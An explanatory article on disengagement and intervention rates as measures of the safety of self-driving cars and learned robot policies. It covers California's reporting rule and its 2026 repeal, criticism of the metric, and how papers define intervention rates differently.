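# Disengagement and intervention rates as measures of how safe a learned policy is

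## What are disengagements and interventions, and why are they counted?

A disengagement occurs when a vehicle's autonomous mode is switched off, either by the person supervising the vehicle or by the vehicle's own system. An intervention, or takeover, occurs whenever a person supervising a machine, such as a car or a robot arm, overrides, corrects or stops it. Companies, regulators and researchers count these events and divide the count by miles, hours, time steps or task attempts to get an intervention rate. When the rate falls, people often conclude that the machine has become safer.

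### The policy and the person watching it

The machine runs a policy, which is the rule that turns what it senses, such as camera images or the angles of its own joints, into its next action. Engineers can write this rule by hand, but a learned policy is trained on data, usually in one of two ways. In imitation learning, a neural network learns to copy what people do in recordings of the task. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error, mostly in simulation, with a numerical reward for progress and a penalty for collisions.

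In *TreeIRL*, a 2025 paper from the self-driving company Motional, Tomov, Lee and colleagues trained part of their driving planner on 1,360 hours of expert human driving. They also explain why policies that copy people need watching. Dangerous moments are rare on the road, so the recordings give the network few examples of how to respond when, say, a jaywalker steps out. Small errors also compound, because a car slightly out of position meets situations slightly unlike its training data, makes a worse choice, and drifts further out of position.

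A supervisor covers for these gaps. At Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, a trained operator in the driver's seat supervises the test car. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the operator as concentrating on monitoring the system and being ready to take control, without having to navigate, plan or steer.

### What happens in a takeover

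During Delphi's tests on Californian roads in 2014 and 2015, the operator always kept one hand on the steering wheel and the other on a toggle switch on the central console. Pressing the switch cut power to the actuators for the throttle, steering, brakes and gear shifter, which gave the operator control of the car. Delphi described this setup in its report to the state, one of seven that *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2018) compared. In other cars, the operator can take over by pushing a pedal or the wheel. The electronics in *Autonomous Electric Race Car Design* (2017) treated any torque above 7.5 newton-metres on the steering wheel, a firm tug, as a human taking over, and then braked the car to a full stop.

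With a robot arm, control passes back and forth more freely. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), the operator corrects the arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for 3D movement. If the gripper drifts past the object it should pick up, the operator steers it back and releases the SpaceMouse, and the policy continues from there. In *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the operator can intervene at any time step, either by shifting the gripper relative to its current position or by setting the joints directly, and one attempt at a task can include several such corrections.

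These takeovers all start with a human decision. Others start when the machine detects a fault and alerts the human, who then has to respond. Lv and colleagues call the first kind active and the second passive. In a typical active case, the car fails to slow for a stopped vehicle and its software detects no fault. In a typical passive case, the car has lost track of its own position. Google's test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond in the events the company could measure.

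A system-started takeover requires both a fault and a monitor good enough to notice it, so a car with poor self-diagnosis would log fewer of them. The same difficulty arises with robots that ask for help when their uncertainty passes some threshold, so *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, recommends reporting intervention figures with details of the detector and its calibration. Between the last quarter of 2014 and the last quarter of 2015, Google's cars went from one system-started disengagement every 1,026 miles to one every 5,749, while driver-started disengagements went from one every 3,398 miles to one every 6,878. The combined figure, which rose from 744 miles to more than 2,800, hid the much slower decline in failures that the software did not notice. About 14 per cent of Google's system-started disengagements were caused by hardware rather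 than the driving software.

### Driver assistance, automated driving and remote help

How much a supervisor has to do depends on the kind of system. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, sorts driving features into six levels, of which Levels 2 to 4 matter here. At Level 2, the feature steers and controls speed, but the human is still the driver and must constantly watch the road and act without waiting for a warning. General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both Level 2. Automated driving proper begins at Level 3, where the system does all the driving while it is on and a person in the seat must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system must also bring itself to safety when something fails. The levels describe the human's intended role, not how well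 the system performs, so a car built for Level 4 may still have a test driver who intervenes often.

A car with no operator in the seat has to get human help remotely. In the SAE International interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, described a driverless car behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the opposing lane. The car signals a person in an operations centre. If that person steers the car past using a joystick and the car's cameras, this is remote driving. If the person sends instructions and the car makes the manoeuvre itself, this is remote assistance. Nobody takes control during remote assistance, so a driverless fleet could rely on people constantly without a single disengagement. The remote worker in Wendling's example also responds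 to a request from the car, whereas an operator in the seat watches for dangers the car has not noticed.

### The safety of the pair and the safety of the policy

Whatever happens on a supervised test happens to a pair, the policy and the human together. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, a study of people correcting robot arms, write the pair's behaviour as a mixture. In slightly simplified notation:

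$$\pi'(a) = g\,\pi_h(a) + (1-g)\,\pi(a)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$, $\pi_h(a)$ is the probability that the human would choose it, and $g$ is the probability that the human is in control at that moment, given what the machine has just been doing. The safety record of a test is the record of $\pi'$. The unsupervised risk is the rate of harm the policy would cause with nobody ready to take over, so that $g$ is always zero. Anyone who plans to remove the human needs to know this risk, because a poor policy under an alert supervisor can have a spotless record and still be far from ready to run unsupervised.

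The intervention rate, measured in time steps, estimates the average of $g$, so it depends on the supervisor's patience and attention as well as on the policy. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot through three manipulation tasks and found that they tended to step in when the robot's progress had stalled for a while. Judged individually, the actions just before a takeover were about as good as those at other times. The intervention rate doesn't distinguish a stalled gripper, which is often only a nuisance, from a dangerous swing of the arm.

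A little bookkeeping connects the count to the risk. Over some stretch of operation, let $H$ be the number of harmful events that the policy would have caused alone and $I$ the number of interventions. Let $U$ be the unneeded interventions, those without which no harm would have followed, and $M$ the missed hazards, dangerous actions to which the supervisor did not respond in time. If each needed takeover prevents one harmful event and each missed hazard leads to one, then

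$$H = I - U + M$$

An ordinary log contains only $I$. In an invented example, a car has 100 takeovers in a month, 95 of them unneeded, and the supervisor misses one hazard, so $H$ is 6. After a software update, over the same distance, there are 50 takeovers, 42 of them unneeded, and the supervisor, now more relaxed, misses two hazards. The takeover rate has halved, but $H$ has risen to 10. The equation is crude, because a takeover can itself cause a crash and an unsupervised policy would drift into situations that the supervised car never reaches. Still, the count of takeovers alone can't rule out such a month.

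Waymo's data allow an estimate of the difference between the policy with an operator and the policy alone. Schwall and colleagues covered 6.1 million miles with operators around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users, including the mildest bumps. Waymo also ran counterfactual simulations to estimate what would have happened if the operator had not taken over, and these produced 29 more contacts. None of the 47 looked likely to cause a severe injury. At least one of the 18 happened in driverless operation, so the supervised cars had at most 17. Without their operators, they would have had about 29 more over the same miles, though this estimate depends on how realistically the simulations modelled other drivers.

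### Why people count takeovers

Counting crashes instead would give too few events to measure safety well. The actual contacts in Waymo's data occurred about once every 340,000 miles, so a small test programme might finish without seeing one, and estimating the rate of serious crashes takes far more driving. Supervision makes crashes even rarer, because the supervisor's job is to prevent them. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), general-purpose AI models steered a Toyota Corolla around a cone course in a parking lot while a driver kept a foot over the brake. All ten failed attempts ended when the driver braked, so it is unknown what would have happened without the driver.

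Tomov and colleagues write that collisions on the road "will always be 0" because the safety driver steps in first. They counted safety takeovers instead, and about 536 miles in Las Vegas were enough to separate four planners. The weakest averaged 1.43 miles between safety takeovers and the best 17.89. In their detailed simulations, the same four had between 0.03 and 0.05 front collisions per run, a much narrower spread. The takeover count is more sensitive than the collision count, but it partly reflects how cautious the driver is. When the team replayed the takeovers in simulation, a substantial number would not have ended in a collision.

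Takeovers are also easy to record, since the electronics that detect one can log it. The rate usually falls, as engineers hope. In *ARMADA* (2025), a system in which people share control of several robots, the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of further training, compared with 8.8 points for an older method. The main claimed benefit is reduced labour, because one person can look after more robots when each needs less help. That would be a good reason to want a lower rate even if the robots were no safer.

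The best-known use of disengagement counts is public reporting. California required companies testing autonomous vehicles on its roads to file yearly disengagement reports until it abolished the requirement in 2026, and outsiders used the reports to rank the companies. Lv and colleagues divided miles by disengagements and got about 1,240 miles per disengagement for Google and about 1.5 for Bosch over the whole first reporting period. They then set 2,000 miles per disengagement as the threshold for mature technology and placed Google above it based on its later months.

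Engineers use the same figure to compare versions of a policy, often explicitly as a measure of safety. *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* (2021), for example, lists the rate of intervention as a safety metric for its test car. Takeovers are also used to train policies. *DRARL* (2025) uses disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou to improve a driving policy, and separates out those with causes outside the policy, such as rubbish on the road. *TakeAD* (2025) replaces the human with a rule-based expert that runs in the background of a simulator. The expert takes over for two seconds when, for instance, its steering differs too much from the policy's, and the policy then learns from what the expert did. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the learning robot a bonus for the steps in which a person was correcting it, which guides its exploration towards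 what the person tried.

All these uses depend on exposure, the mix of roads, traffic, weather or tasks in which the policy operated. The 2021 test car just mentioned drove at about 15 kilometres an hour for safety, half the speed at which the team had collected its data. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a test on the Las Vegas Strip in which the car, with its safety filter on, drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles. All the takeovers happened in zones where the rules required the operator to drive, so a different route would have changed that figure with no change to the policy. For most other cars, driving at a quieter hour, at a fixed speed and on an easy road would also change the figure. Companies choose their own routes and hours, and change them as their programmes grow.

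The number of takeovers per mile can fall because the policy has improved, because the driving has become easier, or because the supervisor has come to trust the machine. A lower rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the policy would do less harm on its own.

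## What did California require companies to report, and why did it stop?

In 2012 California passed a law that let companies test autonomous cars on public roads with a driver on board, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued detailed regulations in 2014. Until 28 April 2026, these regulations required every company with a testing permit to send the DMV a yearly report on its disengagements. The DMV always said the reports were not for ranking companies, but journalists, investors and campaigners used them that way because they had little other information for comparing them.

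### What the rule covered

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies to report a disengagement if the technology had detected a failure or if the test driver had to take control immediately to operate the car safely. For a car with no driver, companies had to report a disengagement if the technology had to be switched off for anyone's safety. This wording left much to each company's judgement.

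A company had to start keeping records on the day it received its permit. Its first report covered the period from that day to 30 November of the following year, which could be as long as 23 months. Later reports covered the twelve months from 1 December, and all reports were due on 1 January. A company that failed to file could lose its permit. In its coverage of the 2023 reports, The Robot Report said the DMV had suspended Pegasus Technology Holdings for not filing.

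The California DMV's form, the *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), had one row for each disengagement. The company entered the date, the vehicle's identification number, the kind of road, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started the disengagement. It also stated whether the car could operate without a driver and whether one was present. In the last column, it described what had happened in language a non-technical person could follow, including any relevant weather, traffic or roadworks. A second table listed each vehicle's disengagements for the year and its autonomous miles for each month.

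On the form, companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven. Readers could count a company's disengagements on city streets but couldn't calculate the rate per mile driven there. They therefore couldn't adjust the company's overall disengagement rate, even roughly, for the types of road its cars drove on.

The form also had no field for severity. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The software may have mistaken a harmless rounding difference for a sign that the car had lost its position, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. A shutdown like this would fill one row on the form, the same as a takeover in which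 the driver braked a little early for a cyclist.

Companies did not have to report tests on private roads or in other states, simulations, or tests of any system below SAE Level 3. Tesla's reports therefore left out its driver-assistance features, although customers used them on California roads every day. For 2019, Tesla reported a single 12-mile autonomous drive, with no disengagements.

Cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service, were also exempt. This mattered little in 2014, when no such service existed, but a great deal later. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. All companies combined drove roughly 23 million test miles over the three reporting years that span this period. The reports must therefore have omitted well over half of Waymo's driving, and the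 omitted miles were the ones that most affected the public.

### The last figures

The final set of reports covers December 2024 to November 2025. The California DMV's February 2026 press release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, put the total at more than 9 million miles, about 4.19 million of them driverless. The DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gave the previous year's total as 4,498,066 miles, only 552,895 of them driverless. The year before that, the total was also above 9 million, so the amount of testing roughly halved and then doubled from one report to the next.

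The campaign group Consumer Watchdog tallied the latest disengagements from the DMV's data for three companies. Its press release, Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, gives these figures:

| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
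| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The miles in the table add up to about 4.7 million. That is close to the statewide total minus the driverless miles, so the table probably covers only tests with a safety driver.

Zoox reported three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo. Chance doesn't explain the gap. If disengagements occur independently, a count of 20 is compatible with a true average of roughly 12 to 31, or one every 39,000 to 99,000 miles. But the gap could have come from the cars, the roads, the drivers or how the companies counted disengagements, and the table doesn't show which. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, while its total mileage dropped by a quarter. Consumer Watchdog called the results unsuccessful and argued that Uber should not be deploying Nuro's technology. The car may have become worse, but Nuro may also have started testing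 it somewhere harder.

### What the critics objected to

One objection was that safety drivers often take over when they don't need to. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, wrote in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) that companies train them to disengage if they feel at all uncomfortable. Templeton recommended replaying each takeover in a simulator to classify it. Sometimes the driver was merely nervous, or another road user had caused the trouble. Sometimes the car would have done something undesirable but harmless, or something dangerous without causing a crash, such as weaving out of its lane when nobody was alongside. In other cases it would have hit something, with results ranging from a small dent to a death. A proper score would have to weight these cases differently.

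Templeton made a similar point about disengagements that the software starts. Modern software constantly checks itself, and when a check fails, it usually logs a warning or passes the problem to other code. During road tests, engineers prefer to hand control to the driver, even though many of these events would never have endangered anyone. In a Robohub article on an earlier year's figures, *California publishes robocar intervention reports*, Templeton also noted that drivers and companies differ in how much doubt prompts a takeover.

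Kyle Vogt, co-founder and chief technology officer of the General Motors-backed company Cruise, published a long attack on the reports in January 2020. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* quotes the main passages, in which Vogt wrote that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists, or because a situation looked alarming even though the car could have handled it. He compared this to sitting in the back of someone else's car and feeling the urge to grab the wheel. According to Claims Journal (2020), he also called it a "myth" that disengagements indicate whether a car is ready for commercial use.

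Waymo went further when the DMV released the 2019 figures that February, writing on Twitter that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities and did not distinguish it from its competitors. A year earlier, Waymo had published a blog post announcing that its miles per disengagement had risen from 5,600 to 11,000.

Others objected mainly to comparisons between companies, because the companies used their permits for very different purposes. Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, found that only Waymo and Cruise had large, general testing programmes in California in 2016, and that no other company drove more than 5,000 miles. Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles, nearly all of them in four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly while it was filming a promotional video. It had reported none the year before, but these two figures don't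 show whether its technology had got better or worse. Apple drove about 118 miles per disengagement in 2019, up from roughly one mile the year before, but it had also cut its testing sharply.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said that "comparing disengagement rates between companies is worse than meaningless" because it "creates perverse incentives" (February 2020 news article, excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*). A company could look good by registering in California and never testing there. It could look even better by driving many easy freeway miles in the state and doing its real testing elsewhere.

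In November 2020, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued on the blog Safe Autonomy that regulators should not be judging which developer is ahead. Their job is to keep people safe on the road, and during testing this depends on a driver who takes over early whenever something looks wrong. Every such takeover worsens the company's disengagement rate. If the next round of funding depends on that rate, managers and drivers will feel some pressure to avoid takeovers in borderline cases. The metric could therefore make testing more dangerous, regardless of how well it measured the technology.

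Koopman also pointed out that progress can make the figure worse. A company that has mastered dry roads should expect more disengagements when it starts testing in the rain, and so should a company that retrains its drivers to be more careful.

Chris Urmson, chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora and a former head of Google's self-driving team, described the same pressure on drivers in an interview for the Claims Journal report. He said drivers will hesitate when they should act if the company or the public judges by the disengagement rate.

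Many of these critics ran the companies being measured, which is a reason to treat their objections with caution. Jim McPherson, a lawyer specialising in autonomous vehicles, found some of the objections valid but said that others "come across as disingenuous". He observed that companies complained that the numbers lacked context but failed to explain each disengagement adequately in the space the form provided.

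The companies had different interests, though. When Waymo and Cruise criticized the metric in early 2020, they had two of the best figures in the state, at 13,219 and 12,221 miles per disengagement, so they weren't simply excusing a poor result. Cruise still had something to gain, since it tested only in San Francisco and any comparison that ignored the roads put it at a disadvantage. Aurora was moving its testing from the road into simulation and had driven just 13,429 fully autonomous miles in California in 2019. Urmson's view that the quality of the miles matters more than the rate suited that strategy.

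Smith and Koopman had no disengagement figure of their own to defend and reached much the same conclusions as the companies, so the central objections don't depend on trusting the companies. The companies are harder to trust on what should replace the reports. Vogt promised that Cruise would publish better data once its cars were ready for deployment. In October 2023, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging began.

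### How to improve the figure without improving the car

The mechanism behind these worries is simple arithmetic. Suppose a company drives $m_1$ miles on freeways and $m_2$ miles on city streets, with $r_1$ and $r_2$ disengagements per mile. Then

$$\text{miles per disengagement} = \frac{m_1 + m_2}{m_1 r_1 + m_2 r_2}$$

A company can raise this number by making the car better, which lowers $r_1$ and $r_2$. It can also drive a larger share of its miles where the rate is already low, or keep some takeovers out of the denominator by preventing them or not reporting them.

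In an invented example, a car needs one takeover every 10,000 miles on freeways and every 1,000 miles in the city. The company makes four changes in turn, none of them to the car.

| Change | Miles reported | Disengagements reported | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: half freeway, half city | 100,000 | 55 | 1,818 |
| Drive nine miles in ten on freeways | 100,000 | 19 | 5,263 |
| Do the remaining city tests in another state | 90,000 | 9 | 10,000 |
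| Encourage drivers to let borderline cases go | 90,000 | 6 | 15,000 |
| Leave out takeovers that look harmless afterwards | 90,000 | 3 | 30,000 |

The company's figure is now more than sixteen times as good. Most of the gain comes from changing where the car drives, which breaks no rule. Encouraging drivers to hold back from intervening is the only change that makes the testing itself more dangerous, and it improves the figure by a factor of just 1.5.

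The evidence that companies did these things varies from step to step. For easy miles, it consists mainly of allegations. Smith and Koopman described what a company could do, and Koopman contrasted a car circling an empty block at four in the morning with one crossing all 446 of Pittsburgh's bridges in a blizzard. Vogt accused companies of limiting disengagements on purpose. He said they "carefully curate demo routes", avoid areas with cyclists and pedestrians, and restrict the manoeuvres their cars attempt, but the quoted passage concerns demonstration rides and names no company. Companies did test on different kinds of road. Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo, Zoox and Aurora also drove in suburbs such as Mountain View or on freeways. The record doesn't show that any company chose its roads to improve its disengagement figure.

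Testing outside California is well documented. Honda and Volkswagen held Californian permits in 2016 but drove no autonomous miles on the state's public roads, preferring private courses or other states. Uber gave up its San Francisco pilot rather than apply for a permit, and went to Arizona and Pennsylvania, where it did not have to report disengagements. In the 2024 reporting year, 20 permit holders did no public-road testing in California. Claims Journal reported that Arizona and Florida had become centres for testing partly because they had no disclosure requirements. This suggests that companies wanted to avoid publishing a figure, which isn't quite the same as wanting to improve one. Moving only the difficult miles out of state would be a narrower tactic, and Waymo's best-known operation outside California, in the Phoenix suburbs, hardly fits it. Templeton expected Waymo's cars to need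 fewer takeovers there than its Californian figure implied. If so, moving those miles out of California would have made Waymo's Californian figure worse.

None of these accounts includes a documented case of drivers being discouraged from taking over. Urmson described a pressure that drivers would feel. Koopman labelled his examples hypothetical, including one in which a driver who has been told to keep the numbers down lets the car run a red light because the junction is empty. Templeton's account of actual training suggests that drivers instead take over at the slightest doubt. However, discouraging takeovers would be the hardest practice to detect, because the form doesn't record a takeover that a driver decides against, and people outside the car may never learn of it unless it ends in a crash.

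Companies filtered takeovers before reporting them, and Waymo was open about doing so. In its report for 2016, it said that its cars switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year and that it considered the vast majority of these occasions routine. It ran counterfactual simulations of its takeovers and, as Harris describes the process, reported only the 124 cases in which the car would have done something unsafe. The rule permitted this, and it makes sense to exclude routine events such as a driver's lunch break. But a company could define "unsafe" too narrowly. Koopman gave the example of a driver taking over near a pedestrian. Leaving the event out is reasonable if the simulation shows that the car would have passed 10 or 20 feet away, but a company that reports only collisions would also leave it out if the car would have passed one inch away.

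### The case for the reports

Even critics of the reports accepted that they filled a gap. Koopman called disengagements a bad metric, and probably a harmful one, but said there was really no other public measure of progress because developers were so secretive. In 2020, Claims Journal described the reports as the only standardised measure available to the American public. Some critics wanted to improve the reports rather than end them. Pete Kelly, managing director of the research firm LMC Automotive, proposed that policymakers state more clearly when a driver should take over and require a fuller account of how the vehicle behaved.

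The DMV never defended the uses of the reports that people objected to. In a release about the reports due in January 2019, it wrote that they were not intended for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about the technology. It repeated the warning about comparisons in 2020, 2025 and 2026. This was a fair description of the reports' purpose, and a company can't blame the DMV for every ranking based on them. Yet the DMV's own form listed each vehicle's disengagements for the year beside its miles, which made it easy to calculate a disengagement rate.

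The reports were also better evidence that a system was immature than that it was safe. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* used the 2016 reports this way, citing 178 failures in 3,125 miles at Delphi, or about one every 18 miles. Nervous drivers or an unusual test can inflate such a rate, but a company whose drivers take over that often still has a lot to explain before it removes them. The public can learn much less from a figure of 20,000 or 60,000 miles between disengagements, because easy roads or drivers reluctant to take over would also produce it. The written descriptions had some value even without a reliable rate. For example, Templeton could see from Waymo's entries that its perception system had occasionally failed to detect something.

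In 2024 Matt Haney, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, introduced a bill that would have extended disengagement reports to every autonomous vehicle on the state's roads, including those already in commercial service. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024), as amended that August, the DMV collected no data once a company moved from testing to full deployment, and driverless cars had been blocking junctions and obstructing emergency vehicles. The bill also cited the public's interest in the highest level of transparency while the state decided how widely to allow such cars.

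The bill would have addressed several weaknesses of the old reports. From July 2025, companies would have had to give the coordinates of each disengagement to five decimal places and break down their mileage by county and by whether a person or the machine was driving. One version of its definition of a disengagement covered any occasion when a human needed to intervene, even if safety was not at stake. From 2028, the DMV would have had to publish the data in machine-readable form. Companies would still have had an incentive to avoid takeovers or choose easy roads, but some of those choices would have been easier to spot.

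The Senate voted 31 to 7 for the bill on 27 August 2024, and the Assembly voted 65 to 4 for it the next day, according to LegiScan's *Votes* page. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 27 September.

### The repeal

By then the DMV had started to rewrite the rules itself. It issued a first draft on 30 August 2024, two days after the bill's final vote, and held a workshop in October. It published the formal proposal on 25 April 2025 and took public comments until 9 June. On 10 June it held a hearing in San Francisco with representatives of manufacturers, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transport agencies. The department revised the text in December 2025 and again in January 2026, inviting comments each time, and adopted it on 28 April.

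In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* for the December revision, the California DMV agreed with commenters who had asked it to collect data on system failures instead of disengagements. The commenters argued that companies risked spending time and money reporting routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety, and that a narrower report would let the department concentrate on the events that mattered.

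The California DMV wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It said the new data would reflect "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". Templeton and Koopman had made a similar argument years before, that a careful driver's early takeover should not count against the car.

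Part of the DMV's explanation doesn't quite match the old rule, though. The DMV described the rule as having required companies to report any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, but the text covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required. According to the passage that Waymo quoted in its 2016 report, the DMV adopted this definition so that companies would not report "each common or routine disengagement". The department was blaming the rule for a burden it had tried to prevent. In practice, companies interpreted the definition differently, so some of the published counts may well have included many precautionary takeovers. That would be a good reason to distrust the numbers, but clearer instructions might have fixed the problem, and it doesn't show that a properly defined count would have been worthless.

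The DMV's enforcement record also supports its judgement. The State Assembly's paper lists only two manufacturers that the department had acted against since it began allowing testing and deployment, Pony.ai and Cruise. In each case, the department first withdrew a permit after a collision. It learned from social media and news reports that driverless cars had begun to stop dead in traffic in San Francisco. More than a decade of disengagement reports had given it no warning of the problem, mainly because companies did not have to file them for the cars that most concerned the public.

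The new regulations require companies to report system failures that make a test driver take over, vehicles stranded in traffic, hard braking and total miles. Companies must report all of these except hard braking for commercial services as well as tests. Nineteen months after the veto of Haney's bill, California adopted the bill's main requirement, regular data from cars already carrying the public. It also dropped the disengagement count, which the bill would have extended to those cars.

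## Do companies and papers count the same thing?

Companies and papers don't count the same thing. California's rule was the only definition of a disengagement that dozens of companies had to share, and even under it they counted different events. Research papers have no common definition. Some count how often a person takes over, some add up the time the person spends in control, and others include times when software overrides the policy without human involvement. All of these measures are called "intervention rate", and they can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

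### One rule, several counts

Under the California Code of Regulations, a shutdown after a detected failure counted as a disengagement whether or not it put anyone at risk, but a driver's takeover counted only if safety required it. A log can show that the driver braked, but not whether safety required it, so someone at the company had to judge each takeover. Companies also had to judge what counted as a failure, because the rule didn't define the term. Losing track of the car's position surely is one, but a camera dropping a single frame may not be.

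For cars without a driver, a shutdown still counted only if safety required it, but it did not have to be urgent. A company with both kinds of permit could file one report if it identified which disengagements fell under each permit. Adding the two counts combined events that had met different criteria.

In 2026, the DMV described the reporting rule as covering even routine deactivations. Waymo reported only 124 of its many thousands of deactivations in 2016, so counting them all would have made its disengagement rate dozens of times higher for the same driving.

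In July 2018, partway through a reporting year, Apple began singling out "important" disengagements, those that might otherwise have led to a safety-related event or a breach of traffic rules. Its 2018 report listed 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. Its published average for the whole year, which included months of much broader counting, was about one disengagement per mile. Some of the rise to 118 miles per disengagement in 2019 may have come from the way Apple counted, so it can't be read as a hundredfold improvement.

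Tesla had little or nothing to report because the rule left out driver assistance. For driver-assistance systems, people often quote "critical" takeovers. In the United States, Tesla owners log their drives on a website called the FSD Community Tracker and mark a takeover as critical if, for example, it avoided an accident or stopped the car from running a red light. Chinese carmakers quote miles per intervention (MPI) and miles per critical intervention (MPCI). Deciding whether a takeover was "critical" takes the same judgement as deciding whether one was "required" in California, and here the car's owner or manufacturer decides. Critical takeovers are a subset of all takeovers, so for the same drives, the miles per critical takeover will be at least as high as the miles per takeover. Comparing one company's critical figure with another's figure for all takeovers therefore makes the first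 company look safer, even if both counted honestly.

### Counting takeovers or counting time

Research papers usually give a formula, which removes some of the guesswork. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, counted both takeovers and time. Their operators corrected several robots, including a two-armed mobile one that put books into a basket and prepared breakfast bowls. On the real robots, the operator holds a small replica of the robot's arm, which follows the policy's movements until the operator touches the grip and takes control. In slightly simplified notation, the two measures for one episode are

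$$K = h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(1-h_{t-1})\,h_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is 1 if the operator is in control at video frame $t$ and 0 otherwise, $T$ is the number of frames in the episode, and $M$ is the number of frames that annotators assigned to some stage of the task. The product $(1-h_{t-1})h_t$ equals 1 only when control passes to the operator, so $K$ is the number of takeovers. $K$ is 5 for an operator who grabs the arm five times for a second each, but 1 for an operator who grabs it once and holds it for a minute. $F$ is the fraction of frames under human control.

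In this study, all three measures fell together over four rounds of correction and retraining. Takeovers per episode fell by 63.4 per cent, the fraction of frames under human control by 69.5 per cent, and the total time under human control per episode by 72.0 per cent. Total time fell more than the number of takeovers, so the average takeover must have become roughly a quarter shorter.

Small technical choices affect both numbers. Ai and colleagues ignored takeovers shorter than 15 frames, which is half a second at their usual 30 frames per second. After the operator lets go, the system keeps the human in control for another half-second on the single-armed robot and 0.3 seconds on the mobile one, to avoid switching back by accident. A brush against the grip should therefore count as a takeover on the single-armed robot, but could fall below the cut-off on the mobile one. Two quick touches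 would merge into a single takeover on either robot.

These rates were measured during training. In each round, the operators supervised the current policy for 25 episodes, and the team then retrained it on the corrections. The fourth round's rate is therefore for the policy before its last retraining. The finished policy has no intervention rate because the team tested it without takeovers and counted successes. It completed an average of 93.9 per cent of its attempts across the eight tasks, up from 25.6 per cent for the starting policies.

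### Pooling steps or averaging episodes

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, also measured time during training, but pooled it. Their rate is the total number of intervention steps divided by the total number of steps the robot took, over three training runs:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i\sum_t h_{i,t}}{\sum_i T_i}$$

where $i$ numbers the episodes and $T_i$ is the length of episode $i$. The policy in these runs is still learning by trial and error, so the rate describes a series of changing policies, and the early, clumsy ones contribute to it as well as the last.

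The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* gives a general formula that first works out the fraction for each episode and then averages the fractions. Allowing for episodes of different lengths, it is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathbb{I}[m_{i,t}=1]$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 whenever an intervention is active. If all episodes have the same length, as in the survey's own version, averaging and pooling give the same answer. Otherwise, pooling gives more weight to long episodes. This matters with robots, because an attempt that goes nowhere often runs until the time limit, while a good one ends early.

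The survey's $m$ is also broader than $h$ because it equals 1 when the robot stops itself or asks for help, even if nobody has touched the controls. The survey presents the rate mainly as a measure of a system operating after training, and pairs it with the success rate achieved with the interventions. Making a robot less likely to ask for help would lower $\rho$ without changing any of the actions the policy proposes.

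*CORA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate mobile phone apps, stretches the term further. Its "over-intervention rate" is the share of steps on which the system calls an automatic checker. Every call counts, whether or not the step was harmful and whatever the checker decides. Correctly blocking a harmful action therefore raises the rate, although the name suggests that it counts only needless interventions.

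### Counting only takeovers for safety

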